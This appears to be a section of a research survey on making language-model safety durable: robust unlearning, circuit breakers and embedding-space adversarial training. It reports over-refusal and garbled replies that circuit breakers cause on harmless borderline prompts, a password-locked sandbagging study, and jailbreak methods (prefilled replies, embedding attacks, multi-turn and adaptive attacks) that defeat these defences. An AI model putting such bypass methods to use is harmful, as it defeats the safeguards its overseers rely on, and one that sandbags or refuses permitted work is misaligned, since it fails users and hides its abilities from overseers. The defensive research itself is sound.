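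On WMDP, the evidence for UNDO is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, and tested it with seven kinds of relearning. It slowed recovery in both biology and cybersecurity, whether the first step was maximum entropy or RMU. But MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the pretraining corpus. They also had no oracle for Gemma, so it isn't clear how much of the slower recovery reflects removal.

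### Making unlearning harder to undo

Other researchers have looked for durable unlearning that takes less compute than distillation. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning is shallow because its early steps switch off the harmful circuits, and training can't erase circuits that are off. MUDMAN therefore trains a copy of the model on the forget set to keep the circuits active, computes the unlearning update on the copy, and applies it to the main model.

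MUDMAN filters the unlearning update weight by weight before applying it. Let $g_u$ be the unlearning gradient for one weight and $g_r$ the gradient for the retain set. The update changes the weight only if the two gradients have the same sign, or $g_u\,g_r > 0$. If three weights have unlearning gradients of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 and retain gradients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02, only the first and third change. MUDMAN also rescales the gradients, which otherwise shrink late in unlearning and slow it down.

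Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN by unlearning Python programming and molecular biology in models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, though they ran TAR without its usual first stage. On WMDP biology, a model put through relearning without any unlearning scored 43.5%. MUDMAN's final score was lower than both this and TAR's, and the filter accounted for most of its advantage over TAR. They leave open whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to recover, and suggest using Deeb and Roger's split of facts to find out.

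Two papers from 2026 use that split, and both explain fast relearning by where in the model unlearning makes its changes. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, broke the activations on forget texts into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. A few dominant components carry most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes those, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. With some simplifying assumptions about training, the share of a change that relearning reverses is roughly

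$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only 2.3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that makes the outputs of one part of each layer differ from the originals. They also tried CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity, in per cent. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6 on this benchmark and 65.1 on MMLU.

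| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU hardly helped RMU by itself. With MLP Breaking, CIR accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points. The best combination reached 31.6% accuracy after relearning, not far above chance, with little loss on MMLU.

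*RepSelect* extends the idea behind CIR. It translated the dominant directions for biology into words and got general ones such as "virus", "RNA" and "the". The minor directions responded to details such as a laboratory technique for one particular virus strain. Ordinary unlearning therefore concentrates its changes on directions that harmless text also uses, and fine-tuning on similar text restores them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 34% of the measured weight changes made by a simulated attacker, 33 to 41% of those made by four older unlearning methods, and about 6% of those made by RepSelect.

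RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring the unwanted behaviour to the surface. It then adds up the unlearning gradients over the whole forget set and finds their 512 strongest directions, with strengths $\lambda_i$. Each gradient is a product of two halves, one of which is an activation. If $a_i$ is the part of that activation that lies along direction $i$, the method in effect shrinks it to

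$$a_i' = \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\,a_i,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. A direction 50 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 2% of its share. The method treats the other half of the gradient the same way, changes the weights once, and discards the adapter.

In the WMDP biology test, each method could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by only a small fixed amount. Relearning then used questions that were not in the exam. After the same relearning, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answers an average probability of 16.8% per token, compared with 14.8% for the model unlearned with NPO and 3.8% for the one unlearned with RepSelect. Across three models and five forgetting tasks, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method.

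Much of that gap existed before relearning, when NPO was at 13.7% and RepSelect at 2.0%. The limit on disturbance was so tight that NPO had barely unlearned anything. Even with a limit thirty times looser, all the older methods stayed above 11% after relearning. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and targeted the same minor directions recovered less than one who used ordinary fine-tuning.

These results count against the view that only distillation or retraining can make unlearning last. They don't establish that the knowledge was removed, because no one has a Llama-3.1-8B trained without the biology text, so we don't know what such a model would score after the same relearning.

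### Slow relearning and absent knowledge

Results from late 2026 also show that how much knowledge retraining recovers depends heavily on the unlearning method. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on just 60 samples from the biology forget set. Accuracy returned to 63%, about the original model's score, after unlearning with NPO alone, but reached only 36% when the paper's own method was added to NPO.

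Some recent tests do include an oracle. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number, and NPO trained this way stayed close to the oracle throughout relearning. *SHRED* (2026) gave unlearned models 40 of the forgotten examples and compared their recovery with what a retrained model learns from the same 40. Its own method resisted relearning well, but the examples come from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, which a model must first learn by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also ran their test on invented birthdays, and their results suggest that unlearning looks more durable for facts learned by fine-tuning than for facts from pretraining. The tests with the best comparison may therefore overstate how well the methods work.

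A model can also relearn a subject more slowly than an oracle that never studied it, so comparing it with an oracle doesn't fully settle whether knowledge was removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from scratch on web text after filtering out the fifth with the most medical content. For some models, they regularly added steps of gradient ascent on medical documents during pretraining. They then measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model with the added steps needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. Applying RMU after filtered pretraining raised the requirement by a factor of only 1.47.

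Filtering lets some medical text through, so the added steps may have erased the medical knowledge that remained. They may also have arranged the weights in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave open which explanation is right. If the second is right, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is absent. Either way, relearning took little data, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model had read in pretraining.

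Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for traces of knowledge without retraining the model. They subtract the activations for a question with the subject's name disguised from those for the same question with the name given. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested, this measure separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors. Among about 45 unlearned models, those with more scatter tended to recover less knowledge when given examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). The relationship could reverse for other attacks, so the measure can't yet establish that knowledge is gone.

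### When suppression may be enough

A company that never releases its weights can reasonably object that this standard is too strict for unlearning, because its users can type prompts but can't retrain the model. RMU's designers considered only such users. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives the objection some support. After gradient ascent on Yi-6B, relearning restored the lost knowledge almost completely, but jailbreaks, other prompt attacks and examples in the prompt did not.

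That protection depends on the method. Some tests in *RepSelect* used prompts that began with five worked questions from the unlearned field, which any chat user could supply. With these examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.517 on WMDP biology without unlearning. After unlearning with NPO, the model scored 0.139 without the examples and 0.511 with them, so the examples almost completely reversed the unlearning. With RMU, the score rose from 0.205 to 0.294, and with RepSelect it stayed at 0.001.

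Deeb and Roger add that hand-written jailbreaks have got through RMU after many automated ones failed, and that nobody can try every jailbreak. A company that only suppresses knowledge is therefore relying on no user finding a prompt that recovers it. The company can watch for such prompts and change the model when it finds one, but a developer who publishes the weights can't repair a shallow edit in copies people have already downloaded.

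## Circuit breakers: redirecting the internal states behind harmful outputs

People can word a request for malware in countless ways, and no developer can train a model to refuse every one. Zou and colleagues therefore train on harmful answers instead of harmful prompts. The model has to compute an answer before it can write it, and they argue that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that elicited it. If training disrupts those activations, a jailbreak that gets past the refusal still won't produce a useful answer. Training then only has to cover the outputs the developer wants to prevent, which are easier to list than the prompts that could lead to them.

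Circuit breakers are named after the devices that cut off an electric current when something goes wrong. When a model with circuit breakers begins a harmful answer, its internal states shift away from those that produce harmful text, and the output turns into nonsense or a refusal. A long answer gives the defence many chances to work, because an attack has to prevent this shift at every token.

### Representation rerouting step by step

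Circuit breakers use representation rerouting, a training method that makes the model's activations on harmful text unlike those of the original model. One of the method's two training sets, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests and answers that Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They removed any example that closely resembled a HarmBench behaviour to keep the later tests fair.

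Llama 3 8B already refuses most harmful requests, which complicates the choice of data. If an example starts with the request, the activations partly reflect the refusal that would normally follow, and those are worth keeping. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers, so that the activations resemble those of a model that a jailbreak has already stopped from refusing. Adding data that bypasses refusal lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

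The retain set contains ordinary conversations and the XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound harmful. For Llama, it also includes refusals of harmful requests. Without those refusals, attack success fell further, to 0.6%, but the model's written answers got worse.

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the original model's activation at some token of a harmful text and $\mathbf{h}'$ the activation of the model in training at the same token. The rerouting loss is

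$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}'}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}'\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the original activation is $(3, 4)$. If training turns it to $(4, 3)$, the loss falls only from 1 to $(3\times4 + 4\times3)/(5\times5) = 0.96$. At $(4, -3)$, the activation is at a right angle to the original and the loss is 0. Turning it further, even to the opposite direction $(-3, -4)$, doesn't lower the loss any more.

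The retain loss is the distance between the new and original activations on retain text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert\mathbf{h}'-\mathbf{h}\rVert$. The weights on the two losses change over the $T$ steps of training. At step $t$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

During training, the weight on rerouting falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while the weight on retention rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$. For Llama, with $\alpha = 10$, the weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Training therefore begins by breaking the harmful activations, then puts increasing weight on repairing any damage to the others.

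Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in the layers up to layer 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

### A right angle instead of a random target

RMU also changes activations on unwanted text, but it pushes them all towards one random vector, whose fixed length the developer has to tune. Rerouting has no fixed target, because any direction at a right angle to the original activation brings the loss to zero, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has a great many of these.

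Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in place of their own cosine loss, which they use for rerouting. On Llama 3 8B, training failed to converge. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss gave lower attack success than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score for written answers (7.1 against 7.5). The advantages of the cosine loss in these tests were therefore more stable training and better written answers.

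Circuit breaking and RMU may have more in common than their losses suggest. The rerouting loss does not depend on the length of an activation, yet activations often became much longer once circuit breaking took effect. Longer activations also caused the forgetting in RMU's predecessor.

Zou and colleagues observed this redirection by supplying the start of a harmful reply and comparing the circuit-broken model's activations with the original model's. From layer 10 onwards, the activations diverged sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words. When unusual spelling disguised a key word, Mistral began writing its reply before the activations diverged.

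### The original results

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent, for some of the ten tests. The averages cover all ten, including the test without an attack.

| Test | Mistral-7B | With rerouting | Llama 3 8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Prompts reworded by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Automated prompt search (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
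| Reply begun for the model | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

On Mistral, the biggest improvement in the table was on the test where the attacker writes the start of the reply. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, so an attacker can defeat it by supplying them. Rerouting also acts on activations later in the answer, which probably explains why it resists this attack better.

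General ability hardly changed. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama, and the average of six other benchmarks fell by at most half a point. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

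Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Attacks that altered embeddings succeeded against it 7.9% of the time, and the success rate was zero in the other nine tests. Its MT-Bench score rose to 8.21. Because Cygnet combines several techniques, these figures don't show how much rerouting contributed.

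Zou and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to a Mistral model that accepts images, and tested it on 133 harmful requests with pictures. An attack that makes small changes to the pixels succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% against the one with circuit breakers. When the original model was told to avoid harmful answers, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time. On two tests of ordinary image tasks, the model with circuit breakers scored within half a point of the original.

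The other experiment used Llama 3 8B as an agent that can call software functions, for instance to send an email. Given 100 requests for harmful actions, the original model complied with 58 and the rerouted one with 8. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with a function call, the original complied with 82 and the rerouted model with 14. Rerouting slightly raised the model's score for ordinary function calls, from 74.8 to 76.0. The training data included examples with images in one experiment and with function calls in the other. The results therefore show that developers can extend the method to new settings, but not that training on text alone would protect an agent.

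### How far protection extends beyond the training examples

Zou and colleagues sorted the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. On Llama, protection was strong in the category a model had trained on, and in other categories it depended largely on how similar they were to that one. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected against other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of training category mattered less for Mistral.

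The developer therefore has to foresee the kinds of harm rather than the prompts that might elicit them. This is an improvement because a list of harms changes more slowly than a list of jailbreaks, but a model may be poorly protected against a harm that nobody thought to include.

Zou and colleagues also asked whether a developer needs to change the activations at all. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, can watch the reply for signs of harm and replace it with a refusal. They trained probes on the same data and set the threshold so that the probes interrupted harmless WildChat conversations about as often as rerouting did. Averaged over five tests, the attack success rates in per cent were:

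| Model | Original | Simple linear probe | Small neural network probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

The neural network probe performed nearly as well as rerouting on Mistral and did better on two of the five tests, including the embedding attack. But these results are probably too favourable, because the attacks weren't designed to evade the probe. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers got past such monitors by also making the activations look harmless. Like a filter, a probe protects only the service that runs it, but that service can combine it with rerouting. The probe can then also detect when a circuit has broken, so that the service can replace the resulting nonsense with a clear message.

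### Whether the defence is attack-agnostic

Zou and colleagues call their approach "attack-agnostic". The term accurately describes the training, which uses no examples of attacks. But if it is read as a claim about protection, it implies that no attack can bypass the rerouted activations and elicit a harmful answer, and later tests contradict this.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) used a stronger version of the embedding attack to raise the success rates from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100% on both models. The paper notes that the attack was equally successful on three other open models, and that such an attacker is unrealistically strong for closed models. But prompts can defeat circuit breakers too, so the weakness isn't limited to attackers who can manipulate embeddings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports 100% success on HarmBench with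 an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, 2025) reports that a jailbreak spread over several turns is highly effective against circuit breakers.

The argument fails even though every harmful answer does have to pass through the model's layers. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the argument's central assumption in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They varied the text of 159 HarmBench behaviours by capitalising random letters or translating it into five languages. They compared how far each defence moved the activations for the varied text and for the plain text. A ratio of 1 would mean that the defence moved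 both equally far. For the variation they moved least, circuit breakers averaged only 0.49 when measured by angle.

Harmful answers with the same content can thus produce activations so different that rerouting affects some much less than others. The training examples cover only some of these activations, and an attacker can look for ways to produce the others. This fits the results for the six categories of harm, where protection was also weaker for categories further from the training examples.

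### The ability stays in the model

Rerouting hides an ability without erasing it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that answered exam questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. Adding a fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After the researchers rerouted the activations for prompts without the password, the same technique recovered nothing, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original, and switching off the rerouting adapter restored the original password lock.

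Rerouting can therefore resist particular attempts at recovery while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. This is weak protection against someone who has the weights. *TamperBench* tested 21 models, including released circuit breaker and contrastive models, and at least one tampering attack succeeded against each.

The experiment also helps explain why WMDP is a poor measure of circuit breakers. Rerouting disrupts a reply as the model writes it, but WMDP is a multiple-choice exam that scores only a single letter, so it can miss the effect. Testing this defence requires judges to read whole answers.

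### What happens to harmless requests

The original paper measured its refusal rate of 6.2% on WildChat, which consists mostly of everyday requests. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are a harder test. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the released circuit breaker models on such requests from a collection called WildJailbreak. The original Llama 3 8B complied with 92.0% of them and the circuit breaker version with only 52.4%. On XSTest, the two were nearly equal, at 85.1% and 85.8%.

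The difference probably arises because the retain set included XSTest, so the model had been trained on those prompts. Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own circuit-breaker model on data that included WildJailbreak, and it complied with 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Circuit breakers seem to preserve compliance with harmless requests that resemble the retain set and to reduce it for other harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

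*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to borderline questions, such as what methamphetamine does to the body. The activations for these questions lie near those for harmful text, so rerouting the harmful activations also moves the borderline ones. X-Boundary keeps the two original losses and adds a third, which pushes the activations for refusals to a right angle with those for borderline questions and their helpful answers. The third loss uses refusals because the other two tend to move harmful activations towards those for refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that Llama 3 8B refused on four tests.

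| Test | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 6.8 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| OKTest | 9.0 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| OR-Bench | 8.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| PHTest | 13.7 | 52.0 | 28.7 |

Lu and colleagues had trained both defences on harmful multi-turn conversations. Both cut the success rate of one automated multi-turn attack from 58.5% to 16.5%, so the extra loss reduced refusals without weakening protection on that test. Circuit breakers can therefore work much better in long conversations when the training data includes such conversations.

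Counting refusals can still miss the damage, because a model with circuit breakers often produces gibberish instead of refusing. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) therefore counted garbled replies to harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench. With circuit breakers that they had retrained, Llama garbled 77.1% of its replies and Mistral 22.1%. Llama's refusal rate fell by 48.6 points, because gibberish isn't counted as a refusal. The MT-Bench score dropped by only 0.18 and MMLU by 1.6 points. Measuring only attack success, refusals and general ability would not have revealed that the model was useless for most of these prompts.

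That result is for one retrained version, and Zou and colleagues did count improbable text as refusal in their WildChat test. But the result shows that the method can go badly wrong on borderline requests without the usual scores revealing it.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *HiddenGuard* that changing whole representations is too coarse. Their system leaves the model's weights unchanged and runs a second network beside it, which reads the activations and blanks out individual harmful tokens, so the user can keep the harmless parts of an answer. They report an F1 score above 90%, which combines the share of harmful tokens the system catches with the share of flagged tokens that are actually harmful. Because the second network is separate from the model, HiddenGuard is closer to a filter than to a way of hardening the model itself.

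### Giving harmful activations a destination

The rerouting loss specifies what harmful activations should stop resembling, but not what they should become. Several successors add a destination.

RepBend, from Yousefpour and colleagues, trains a model to increase the distance between its new and original activations on harmful text, whereas circuit breakers only train the two to be orthogonal. Another loss term makes the new activations on harmful text more similar to one another, so that the model responds consistently, ideally with a refusal. Across eight attacks on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 3.1% for RepBend and 8.0% for the released circuit breaker model.

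RepBend's weakness is that it rewards distance without an upper limit. As with gradient difference in unlearning, training can keep rewarding greater damage, and Simko and colleagues point out that it needs careful stopping rules. In their tests of the released RepBend model, accuracy on school mathematics problems had dropped from 75.4% to 49.1%, while circuit breakers left it unchanged.

Simko and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which compares two distances instead of maximising one. For a harmful text, let $\mathbf{h}$ be the original activation, $\mathbf{h}'$ the new one, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}'$ the average new activation over the harmful texts in the batch. With a distance measure $d$ and a margin $m$, the loss is

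$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(d(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{h}}') - d(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{h}) + m\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the new activation is closer to the harmful average than to its old position by at least the margin. With a margin of 0.5, an activation 0.5 from the harmful average and 0.8 from its old position has a loss of 0.2. Once training changes those distances to 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is zero and no longer moves the activation. A matching loss for harmless text keeps each activation near its original position and away from the harmful average. Simko and colleagues show that the losses of circuit breakers and RepBend are simplified special cases of theirs. Neither of those two losses explicitly separates harmful activations from harmless ones.

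They also train a small module that attacks the model by altering its activations, and use the altered activations as harder examples. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of an embedding attack on Llama 3 8B. The attack was run with six settings on each of 41 requests, and only the most harmful of the six replies counts. The two judges are HarmBench's own judge and StrongREJECT, a classifier that grades how harmful a reply is.

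| Defence | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Contrastive | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Contrastive with harder examples | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The two judges give very different results. Simko and colleagues suspect that HarmBench's judge relies too much on how a reply begins, so it counts a reply as a successful attack even if it opens with agreement and then collapses into nonsense, which is how a circuit breaker should work. The harder examples made the contrastive defence worse according to HarmBench's judge, but more than halved the attack success rate according to StrongREJECT. Both judges rank the contrastive versions above circuit breakers, and this agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

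It is less certain how well the contrastive method preserves the model's abilities. Simko and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability on Llama. Wertheizer and colleagues tested the method on harmless borderline prompts and found that 28.4% of replies were garbled on Llama and 33.6% on Mistral. Mistral's MMLU score also fell by 32.3 points.

AnchorRep addresses attacks developed on one open model and then used against another. Such attacks may carry over because the two models arrange harmful prompts in a similar way, with the same prompts close together and the same ones far apart. AnchorRep trains an adapter to make this arrangement unlike that of a second, frozen model. Other losses move harmful activations towards refusal and keep harmless ones in place. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Within families of related models, attacks carried over more often between similar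 models (rank correlation 0.91), but between families the correlation was negative (−0.34).

The defence was trained on only 30 harmful prompts and no examples of attacks, but it kept the success rate of these attacks at or below 1.1% on five models and garbled none of the replies to harmless requests. Circuit breakers had already stopped such attacks about as well on Llama and Mistral, so the improvement is in handling harmless requests. Attacks on the embeddings still succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two largest models, which have 14 billion weights each.

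## Continuous adversarial training: practising against attacks in embedding space

At every step of adversarial training, an algorithm attacks the current version of the model, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the model answers safely despite the attack. Circuit breakers, by contrast, train on harmful answers and never show the model an attack. Adversarial training is well established for image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after tiny changes to the pixels. Continuous adversarial training applies the method to language models by shifting the numbers in the embeddings instead of changing the words.

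### A search inside every training step

Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the answer the developer wants, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. $T(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ the attacker may make to the prompt. The inner step searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss under that change.

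Suppose an attacker can choose among three changes, which give the model losses of 0.5, 1.1 and 3.0. Training works on the third because it has the highest loss. If an update lowers that loss to 0.4 and leaves the others the same, the second change becomes the worst, and the next search should find it. The search has to continue throughout training because an attack on the old weights may fail on the new ones, so the speed of the search largely determines how much compute the training takes.

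Searching over words is slow. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 has about $10^{102}$ possible combinations. The gradient measures how a small change in each number would affect the loss, but it is only a rough guide because one token can't be changed slightly into another. GCG, the automated prompt attack, therefore has to run the model on hundreds of candidate prompts at every step. Mazeika and colleagues put the time needed to produce one attack prompt against a model with 7 billion weights at 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

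HarmBench introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) to make training against GCG practical. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and slightly improves a few of them at each training step, instead of starting each one from scratch. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool for variety. Training Mistral-7B this way took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR's reworded prompts.

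An attacker can change embeddings by small amounts, and so can search for an attack by following the gradient. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, used embeddings that matched no words to get Llama 2 7B to start complying with every harmful request in their test, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes.

### The allowed shifts and the signed step

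Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put this kind of search inside the training loop. Their set of allowed changes is

$$T(x) = \{\delta : \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } i\},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the shift in the embedding of token $i$. Each token may move by at most $\varepsilon$, and all of them may move at once. For an eight-token question to Llama 3 8B, the search could adjust 32,768 numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ relative to the average size of a model's embeddings. For their models with 7 billion weights it was 0.05 or 0.075.

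In the general formula, the attacker only tries to make the right answer less likely. Someone who misuses a chatbot wants a particular wrong answer, so Xhonneux and colleagues use a targeted search. For each harmful request, the training data supplies a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, and the search looks for the shift that makes this answer most likely. It repeats the step

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

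ten times, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number's gradient. If the gradient for a three-number embedding is $(0.02, -3, 0.4)$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the step is $(0.01, -0.01, 0.01)$. After three such steps the shift is $(0.03, -0.03, 0.03)$, with a length of 0.052, so under a limit of 0.05 it would have to shrink slightly.

### The CAT loss

The first of their two methods, CAT, has a loss with three terms:

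$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}.$$

The "toward" term rewards the safe answer $y$, which is always the same short refusal. The "away" term penalises the harmful answer. Both terms use the shifted prompt. The utility term is ordinary training on harmless conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, without any attack, and keeps the model from refusing everything. The training data contained seven of these conversations for every harmful example.

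For example, suppose that under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer 0.5. The first two terms add up to $(2.30 - 0.69)/2 = 0.80$. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.01, the sum falls to $(0.51 - 4.61)/2 = -2.05$.

Like gradient difference in unlearning, the away term can be lowered without limit. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs, usually at −5 for the logarithm in the away term and 0.5 for the one in the toward term, beyond which further progress barely lowers the loss. If each answer were a single token, these cut-offs would correspond to a probability of 0.7% for the harmful answer and 61% for the refusal. They also tried R2D2's away term, $-\log(1 - f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta))$, which cannot fall below zero,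 but found no setting at which the model was both robust and useful.

### CAPO and its target margin

The second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a way of training a model to prefer one of two answers by a fixed margin. CAPO measures the margin against the original model $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

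The margin $h$ is zero if the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer are the same in the model under attack as in the original model without an attack. The constant $\beta$ sets the target margin, which is $1/(2 \times 0.25) = 2$ for $\beta = 0.25$. A model at $h = 0.5$ then has a loss of $(0.5 - 2)^2 = 2.25$. At the target, the odds under attack are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original model's odds without an attack.

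The loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short, since $h = 3.5$ also gives a loss of 2.25. Training therefore stops increasing $h$ once it reaches the margin, which helps to explain why CAPO can omit the utility term. Only the model being trained receives the shifted prompt. In related experiments, attacking the original model's prompt as well made training unstable.

### What the shortcut saves

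Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack prompt. It runs five steps of 513 forward passes each, plus five backward passes. CAT and CAPO need 20 passes, ten forward and ten backward, so R2D2 needs 128.5 times as many.

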